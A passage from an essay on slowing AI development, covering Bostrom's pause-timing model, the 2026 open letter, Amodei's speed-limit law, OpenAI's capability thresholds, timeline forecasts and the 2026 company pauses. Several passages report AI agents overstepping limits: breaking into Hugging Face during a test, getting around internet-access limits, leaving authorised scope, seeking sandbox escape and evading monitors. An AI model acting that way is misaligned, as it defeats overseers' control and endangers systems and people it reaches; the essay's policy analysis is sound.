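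The principle is hard to apply when one piece of research serves both purposes. Christiano helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It was alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought in money for larger models.

### Safety research before and after AGI

Bostrom's timing rule assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the risk every year. Later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he drops this assumption and divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any pause before they deploy it fully.

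In Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker predecessors, and they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. In Phase 2, they can run the system itself in confinement, look for ways it fails, change it, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI arrives, which he calls a "safety windfall". The burst fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

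In the fourth of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. The rate rises to 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI, then falls to 25 percent for the following year, 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk then falls in three steps:

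- When AGI arrives, it is 50 × 0.9⁵ = 29.5 percent.
- After another 0.3 years, it is 29.5 × 0.3^0.3 = 20.6 percent.
- After one more year, it is 20.6 × 0.75 = 15.4 percent.

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is at the end of the third step, 1.3 years after AGI. The pause ends there because people should accept more risk when waiting longer would remove little of it. His results imply that the highest acceptable risk is roughly 10 percent while safety improves by 25 percent a year, and roughly 20 percent once that rate drops to 10 percent. A risk of 15.4 percent would therefore be too high at the faster rate but acceptable at the slower one.

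At the Phase 1 rate, the same reduction in risk would take 6.2 years. A one-year delay before AGI removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, while a one-year pause right after AGI removes 43 percent.

The pauses below are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his rates of progress.

| Risk of launching today | Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.5 months | 2.5% |
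| 20% | 11.8% | 3.6 months | 8.2% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 1.3 years | 15.4% |
| 80% | 47.2% | 3.0 years | 20.6% |
| 95% | 56.1% | 4.5 years | 20.9% |

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The table supports the second half of Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a pause is most useful just after AGI arrives. He supports the first half with another calculation, in which people can choose when AGI arrives as well as how long to pause. With a 50 percent starting risk, the best launch date is then about four years away instead of 6.3. Developers might reach AGI in 2.8 years and then pause for 1.3. Safety researchers would have less time, so the risk at launch would be 19.5 percent instead of 15.4. But people now alive would gain on average, because fewer of them would die while waiting.

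Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would agree with delaying launch once AGI arrives, but not with hurrying to reach AGI. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, they should wait about 39 years after AGI, though most of the benefit comes early. Counted from the arrival of AGI, humanity's chance of survival is 70 percent with an immediate launch, 84 percent after a wait of 1.3 years, 90 percent after 6.3 years and 92 percent after 39.

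Bostrom has no data on how large the burst in safety progress will be, since nobody has an AGI to study. But his other tables imply that a pause after AGI would be worthwhile even without a burst. If safety kept improving by 10 percent a year throughout, the best pause would last about 3.4 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 21 percent.

A bigger problem is that his model assumes all the danger from AI comes at launch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any launch. An AGI could likewise escape or be stolen while researchers are studying it. If each month of study carried a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, the 1.3-year pause would raise humanity's chance of survival only from 70 to 72 percent. So researchers must be able to study an AGI safely before anyone has a good reason to build one quickly.

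The dangerous period may also begin before developers have a complete AGI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks going slowly matters most when AI takes over AI research, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The article mentions estimates, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times faster. At 20 times the speed, a year's progress would take about 18 days, so a company that planned to stop at AGI might pass it before its managers agreed they had reached it.

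In Bostrom's last model, developers decide when to launch as they learn more. They start out not knowing how dangerous their system is and test it each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing moves the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years after AGI and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. The expected pause is under five months if the initial risk was really 1 percent and 5.6 years if it was 99 percent, so no fixed pause would suit both systems. But testing helps only if the people in charge will hold back a system that fails and the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

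### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom describes three ways a pause might come about. In one, a developer that reaches AGI before its competitors could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. If the danger were obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too.

But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If Bostrom is right about the burst, even a pause of a few months would help. With AGI five years away and a 50 percent risk today, a three-month pause would cut the risk from 29.5 to 21.8 percent, over half the reduction from the full 1.3-year pause.

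A government moratorium could last much longer, and perhaps longer than it should. Bostrom worries that a government would exempt national security, pushing AI work into military programmes with less public oversight and perhaps weaker alignment efforts. He also thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for technical reasons are more likely to lift it on time than a mass movement that regards the very idea of superintelligence as shameful. He thinks it might be better in theory for a government to allow any system that meets a safety standard instead, but that the criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

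An international prohibition with good inspection might avoid the military loophole. However, Bostrom considers it the pause most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Strict enforcement might also lead towards a global totalitarian system. If enforcement were weak, states that refused to sign or cheated would continue developing AI. He suggests a narrower deal might be practical if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle.

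A pause can come too early. If people pause before there is much to learn, they may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An early pause also leaves more time for an overhang to build up.

### The open letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may need more time. They add that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical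 and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

In their open letter, employees at frontier AI labs asked only for the means to slow AI down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They don't propose who should use those means, what evidence would justify using them, or when a slowdown should end. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Gold instead describes the letter as a call on the government to slow AI down.

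This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The request makes sense even for someone who wants AGI soon. In Bostrom's model, the most valuable months of a pause come just after AGI arrives, and governments could make little use of them if they still had to work out how to check each other's data centres. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who signed the letter, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

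### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further and called for slower progress now, citing AI's growing part in AI research and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the simple ones of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing after AGI, except that Amodei thinks the good period for safety research has already begun. If he is right, a year of delay now would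 reduce risk by more than the 10 percent that Bostrom's fourth scenario allows before AGI.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He expected legislation to be slow, so he wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily and the evaluators to check that companies followed them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

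By the end of November, Amodei had outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier of AI generally. Under the speed limit, the most specific of these proposals, a company that finished a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Congress would impose the wait, and a qualified agency could extend it, as Freedom Bunker reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Otherwise it would end automatically. The company could continue to train and sell models throughout the wait.

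Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself. Safety research is exempt, which makes this a small-scale example of differential technological development. Anthropic can use a new model for alignment research on the day it is finished, but must wait two weeks before using it to help build a more capable successor.

The wait would cause little delay at present, when months pass between major models, but it could slow development a great deal if AI systems began to redesign themselves quickly. If 90 days must pass before each model can work on the next, a company can complete about four rounds of self-improvement a year. With a 60-day wait it can complete six, and with a 14-day wait 26. If every round raises ability by 50 percent, as in the earlier illustration of Good's argument, four rounds multiply ability by about 5, six by about 11, and 26 by almost 38,000.

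The rule limits how often a model can improve its successor, but not how much. A single round that made a model ten times as capable would be legal. Companies might also stop producing distinct models and update one system continuously. The law would then have to specify how much change makes a model new.

### Altman and Brockman's limit on superiority

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, however fast AI advances. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

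They propose to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a text has N words and the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came in position i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower values are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it.

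Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to improve by luck. But two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and units and neither has trained on that text. Perplexity also does not capture everything that makes a model dangerous. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the other evaluations would have to detect much of the danger.

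Altman and Brockman want the main test for the first threshold to be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. They observe that more capable models have become harder to monitor. Since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests, OpenAI might already have trouble meeting a strict version of its own condition.

They do not say who would enforce the limits. They want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind competitors, and they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They would keep limits even if alignment were solved, because they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system that was vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people became more capable.

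This makes the proposal stricter in one respect than the demand for a prohibition until alignment is solved. It could also harm the people Bostrom has in mind. If a cure for ageing needs a system more capable than the limit allows, they will go on dying even if that system would do exactly what its developers intended. Altman and Brockman leave open whether the limit would be that low, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

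### Postponing superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 to postpone superintelligence until 2040, a far longer delay than Amodei hopes for. If safety improvements cut the risk by 10 percent each year, a 50 percent risk would fall to about 11 percent in fourteen years, but if they cut it by only 1 percent each year, it would still be 43 percent. At present death rates, about 870 million people would die of ordinary causes during those fourteen years.

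Of Bostrom's three kinds of pause, only an international one could plausibly last that long. No company is fourteen years ahead of its rivals, and Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Governments would also need to agree on what happens if researchers solve alignment in 2033 or still haven't solved it by 2040. A date is easier to verify than a safety condition, but it can be too early or too late.

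### Are the limits too weak?

People who fear superintelligence most tend to find these proposals too weak. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts they would be effective. He thinks a company such as Meta or xAI could satisfy almost any legal requirement for a report without revealing much, and he notes that Anthropic itself has one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. The major companies already test their models before release, so a law requiring testing would change little unless bad results had consequences. He also reports that evaluators have less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

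A waiting period may be easier to check than a risk report. An evaluator would need to know when a company finished training a model and which model its researchers used afterwards, and the company's records should show both. The exemption for safety work is a bigger problem. Researchers could use a new model to make training more reliable, call the project alignment work, and end up with a more capable successor. Evaluators would have to judge each project's purpose, and Christiano's method shows how hard that can be.

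Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei never justifies his belief that careful engineering can make the risk very small. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to think the company would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but his fear of authoritarian states is only a reason not to stop alone. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely, would also count against a universal pause. Someone who expects a launch to kill everyone will not share that confidence, and so will give the benefits little weight.

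Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. When Anthropic suggested a temporary slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric before a stock-market listing and said the company did not plan to slow down, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. That charge is weaker now, because OpenAI says that it paused some of its training in September and lost real ground to competitors, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by six weeks. Still, Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei recommends to Congress. He replies that the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He also argues for a law because a company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would fall behind.

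### Would the limits entrench large companies?

Other critics fear that the proposals would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for frontier companies to favour those that can afford many lawyers. He thinks these companies could help write the rules and then keep everyone else out.

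The objection about officials is a good one, and Bostrom has similar worries about regulators and enforcers. It is strongest against the agency's power to extend a wait. An official who wanted to harm a company could do little under a fixed 90-day rule, but could stop its research altogether if extensions were unlimited. Congress could reduce this risk by capping extensions or letting companies appeal to a court, though a cap would also limit what the agency could do about a dangerous model.

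Whether Le Pogam's second point holds depends on the rule. The waiting period would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so a video start-up would probably never face it, and a company that was catching up could keep working while the leaders waited. Such a rule weakens incumbents. Audits and embedded evaluators could favour incumbents, because much of their cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Limits on capability could also favour them. If every leading company had to stop at the same threshold, they would compete on price, customers and computing power, where the largest have the advantage.

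Altman and Brockman write that they want an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed rather than a race with one winner, but nothing in their two principles secures this. Amodei is more specific. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he opposes using a federal law to stop states from adopting stricter ones in most areas, and he says that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that merely wanted to write the rules in its own favour would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

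## How much delay social obstacles cause

Amodei wants Congress to impose a speed limit on AI, and the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 would also use law to slow it down. Wars, recessions, existing regulations and public opposition may already be slowing it, and anyone who forecasts a singularity has to decide how much delay to expect from them. Many forecasters never state how much they assume, but two published their estimates in 2023.

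### Ten conditions for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, entered it in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define AGI more strictly than most people do. AI systems must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs (they use $25 an hour), and companies must already have deployed them on a large scale.

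They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. Five conditions concern technology and industry, and five require that nothing derails the work. They also give figures for 2100. The two subtotals in each column are calculated from their numbers.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
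| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| *All technical conditions* | *1.1%* | *57%* |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
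| Depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| *No derailment of any kind* | *38%* | *72%* |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Social obstacles are only a small part of why the forecast for 2043 is so low. If nothing could derail the work, the forecast would rise only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. By 2100 the technical conditions are much easier to meet, and ruling out derailment would raise the forecast from 41 to 57 percent. Social obstacles matter only if engineers would otherwise succeed, so they most affect the forecasts of people who are optimistic about the technology.

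The definition matters for the same reason. Someone who only wants to know whether AI could take over AI research can ignore the conditions about robots and a worldwide workforce of machines, and perhaps the one about running costs. The first two conditions together have a 24 percent chance of being met by 2043. The five derailments would cut this to 9 percent, a loss of 15 points, compared with less than one point in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own forecast.

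Allyn-Feuer and Sanders examine war most carefully. Six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had estimated a 14 percent chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36 percent over fifteen years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on a 40 percent chance of severe war by 2042, partly because a country that sees a rival close to AGI might attack it. They estimate a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, since Taiwan made 92 percent of the most advanced chips in 2019. Multiplying the two gives their 30 percent chance that war derails AGI.

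They count one depression in about 200 years that slowed technology, which gives a 10 percent chance of another in twenty years, and assume that half of such depressions would cause enough delay to matter. For regulation, they guess without any calculation that people have a 30 percent chance of stalling the technology. They also guess that early AGIs have a 10 percent chance of stalling it, either by warning people or for reasons of their own, as in Chalmers's case of systems that decline to build successors.

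These are all probabilities of missing a deadline, so they do not measure how long a delay would last. If AGI were otherwise due in 2042, a law that delayed it by two years would count as a complete derailment in a 2043 forecast, while a far longer delay might not count at all if AGI still arrived by 2043. The plan for 2040 would postpone superintelligence by about ten years from 2030, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, but that would hardly affect a 2043 forecast.

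Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think short delays could be decisive because they assume that if AGI arrived by the deadline at all, it would arrive in the last few years. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower the odds of derailment substantially. At the rate they assume, the chance of a severe war in the next five years is about 12 percent rather than 40.

### Objections to the multiplication

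Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct even if the conditions depend on one another, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for this with war and regulation, where they raise the risk because AGI would be close. For depression, they seem to use the historical rate. But a world that has avoided a great war and a severe pandemic has avoided two likely causes of a depression, so their 95 percent chance of avoiding one is probably too low. The error is small, though. Even if all five derailments overlapped as much as possible, the chance of escaping them all would be 70 percent instead of 38, and the final forecast would be 0.7 percent.

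Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also mislead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to survive six stages and had a roughly even chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages has a better than even chance at the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this example and concede that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They reply that their conditions are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that the same method gives 41 percent for 2100.

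That reply shows the method can produce a high number, but it does not show that the figures for 2043 are right, and small errors in them multiply together. If each of the five technical probabilities should be a fifth higher (72 percent instead of 60, for example), the forecast would be 2.5 times as large. Removing every derailment (war, regulation, pandemics, depressions and cautious machines) would multiply it by 2.7, so a modest, consistent bias in the technical estimates matters about as much as all the derailments combined.

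A third problem is double counting. Suppose that AI would advance by 12 units a year without recessions or permits, and that these ordinary obstacles reduce this to 10. A forecaster sees 10 units a year in the record and correctly predicts that the next 100 units will take ten years. If she then cuts the rate by a sixth to allow for recessions and permits, she counts the same obstacles twice and predicts twelve years. She should lower the rate only for obstacles that are worse than those already in the record.

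A war over Taiwan passes this test, because no such war happened while the trends were forming. A once-in-two-centuries depression mostly passes it too. Regulation is less clear. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already allow for the years that power plants take to get approval, and for the cooperation needed from regulators and local residents, when they estimate whether industry can make enough chips and power. Part of their 46 percent is therefore social, so the table understates society's share. A moratorium on data centres could belong in either half.

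Their technical figures are now mainly of historical interest. They called growth of about 50 percent a year in Nvidia's data-centre revenue "blistering" and doubted it could last until 2042. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Revenue and capacity are different measures, but the investment boom has clearly been larger than a cautious forecaster would have assumed in 2023.

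### Forecasts that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, leaves social delay out of its forecasts. Until August 2026 it was unclear whether the forecasts included it. The project's published notes implied that they allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns, but its members had given this little thought, and some were assuming there would be no slowdown. They then decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

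Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". A leading AI company that had one would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their simplest model, u is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers, and u − 1 doubles at regular intervals of D months. If u is u₀ today and must reach u₁, the wait is

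D × log₂((u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup factor of 20, and that the speedup factor minus one doubles every five months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, in May 2028. If AI now makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the wait is 33 months. A factor of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study it thinks is biased downward. Uncertainty about the current speedup can therefore move the date by a year, even without any delay from laws or war.

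The formula has no term for society, but society still affects its inputs. Kokotajlo bases the doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who work under budgets, security rules and chip shortages. He therefore extrapolates the speed a company has actually achieved, which may be slower than the fastest technically feasible speed.

By November the forecast dates were much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This means a system so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report of 5 November, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic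 was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November.

Outsiders can check little of that report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites contrary evidence from OpenAI's data on the real tasks its own staff give to AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario or an extrapolation of METR's tests implied.

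These revisions are large compared with any social delay measured so far. In January the group expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, said at the time that "enormous inertia" in institutions, infrastructure and politics slows everything down. By April Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Social inertia cannot have changed much between January and November, so the forecasts moved because the forecasters changed their minds about the technology.

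To turn a full-speed forecast into an unconditional one, someone has to add the chance of a slowdown and its effect. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, but only 10 percent if companies or governments slow down, and that a slowdown has a 30 percent chance of happening. The unconditional forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

So two people who agree entirely about the technology can still put the probability of the milestone on opposite sides of 50 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts it somewhat below 50 percent and notes that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timeline. But he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to this milestone existed by the end of 2028, so he seems to disagree with the group partly about the technology.

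A legislator deciding whether to act needs the full-speed forecast, because she wants to know how long she has if nobody intervenes. An unconditional forecast might give a late date because the forecaster expects legislatures to act, and she could wrongly conclude that she doesn't need to. A pension fund or a student choosing a career has no such influence over the date and needs the unconditional forecast, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to provide.

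Forecasts that assume full-speed development are harder to test. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the group can say that the pauses of 2026 and 2027 amounted to a substantial deliberate slowdown. Goertzel's countdown, which assumed that people would really try, had the same weakness. Forecasters can fix this by stating in advance how long a pause must last, and at how many companies, before the forecast no longer applies.

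### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, criticizes people who worry about AI for treating any economic incentive as irresistible. She says they act as if a technology that cannot be stalled forever cannot be stalled at all. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks caution has slowed drastically, though she presents the list as guesses. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Three cases on the list show how much the reasons for slowing a technology, and the results of doing so, can differ.

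The best-known voluntary pause in research involved recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Scientists complied until the following February, when they agreed at a conference at Asilomar in California to resume most of the work under safety rules. American guidelines in 1976 prohibited a few experiments and required containment for others. The strict pause lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made with the technique, so any delay to the technology was probably short.

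The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, most of them worked at universities on public money, and few companies had yet invested in the results. They could also make the work safer by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI developers can use sandboxes, but OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which microbes do not do.

Human cloning has stayed on hold far longer. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and in the thirty years since, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Many countries forbid human cloning, but no binding global treaty does. Grace finds it striking that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, despite having no explicit agreement, even though she thinks both could make them more competitive. China imprisoned one of its own scientists for editing the genes of babies.

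Human cloning shows that shared disapproval can hold back a technology across rival countries for decades. But there is little urgent demand for cloning. Couples have other ways of having children, the procedure often fails in animals, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait more than twenty years for the benefit. A better AI model, by contrast, can bring in money within weeks of its release.

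Nuclear power is closer to AI in cost and economic value. American regulators authorised no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. France built most of its reactors in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. So a slowdown of more than thirty years in the United States did little to stop France. Caution was only one cause of the American slowdown. Construction costs also rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and coal and gas were available instead.

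A French reactor does not harm an American utility, but a company that falls behind in AI may lose its customers, and a government that falls behind may fear for its security. Large data centres do resemble large reactors in needing land, enormous investment, grid connections and the consent of local officials, so opponents can find and delay them. In the nuclear case, people slowed construction, but the knowledge of how to build a reactor survived, as the knowledge of how to train a model would survive a ban on data centres.

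In these three cases, the long delays came where people had good substitutes or little to gain, and the scientists who most wanted to continue paused for only a few months. Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Grace's list contains technologies that people succeeded in slowing and omits those they tried and failed to slow, so it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

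Another of her examples is penicillin, which nobody was trying to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Evidently, a technology can be economically valuable and still be developed slowly. AI is no longer neglected in that way, so a slowdown now would have to come from opposition, shortages or the developers' own caution.

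### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company suspended pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28.

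OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access on September 20, the company announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so at least some of these restrictions must have ended within about eight weeks.

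It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report of September 28. By November 19, GPT-6.2 Astra was available and level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. Cancelling a release need not slow research, because the company can still learn from the model internally.

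Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary, as Lotz reports.

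Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. That fairly describes what Anthropic is risking, but six weeks is a small delay to superintelligence. The ten-year postponement in the plan for 2040 is almost ninety times as long.

A six-week pause may delay superintelligence by less than six weeks. If every company stopped all work for six weeks, each later step would come six weeks later, however explosive progress became afterwards. But the companies paused at different times, each stopped only part of its work, chips kept arriving, and researchers kept thinking. A pause at one company delays the frontier only if no rival would have reached the same point as soon. The pauses of 2026 probably delayed each leading company by some weeks, and the frontier by less.

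### Data centres and war

Limits on data centres could last longer, because politicians impose them and developers cannot lift them. New York adopted a pause in July, according to *The Week Ahead on Wall Street* (Heffernan, 2026). The candidates who won this autumn's elections for governor in Texas and Georgia had called for moratoriums during their campaigns. On November 3, voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres. Two days later, an index of semiconductor shares fell by more than 12 percent, which the Associated Press attributed partly to investors' fear of moratoriums.

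The election had not stopped construction in Texas, where the new governor had yet to take office. At the federal level, a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards, but it has not left committee. Heffernan, an investor who recommends buying AI shares, expects it to fail even though Democrats won both chambers. He cites counts of 254 Democratic seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. He has a financial interest in the bill failing, but on these counts Democrats could not override a veto without many Republican votes.

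He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that short-term state and local moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned construction. Suppose the moratoriums removed 45 percent of all new American capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If that share still holds, the world would add about a third less capacity. Because additions grow about 2.5-fold a year, this would set them back five months.

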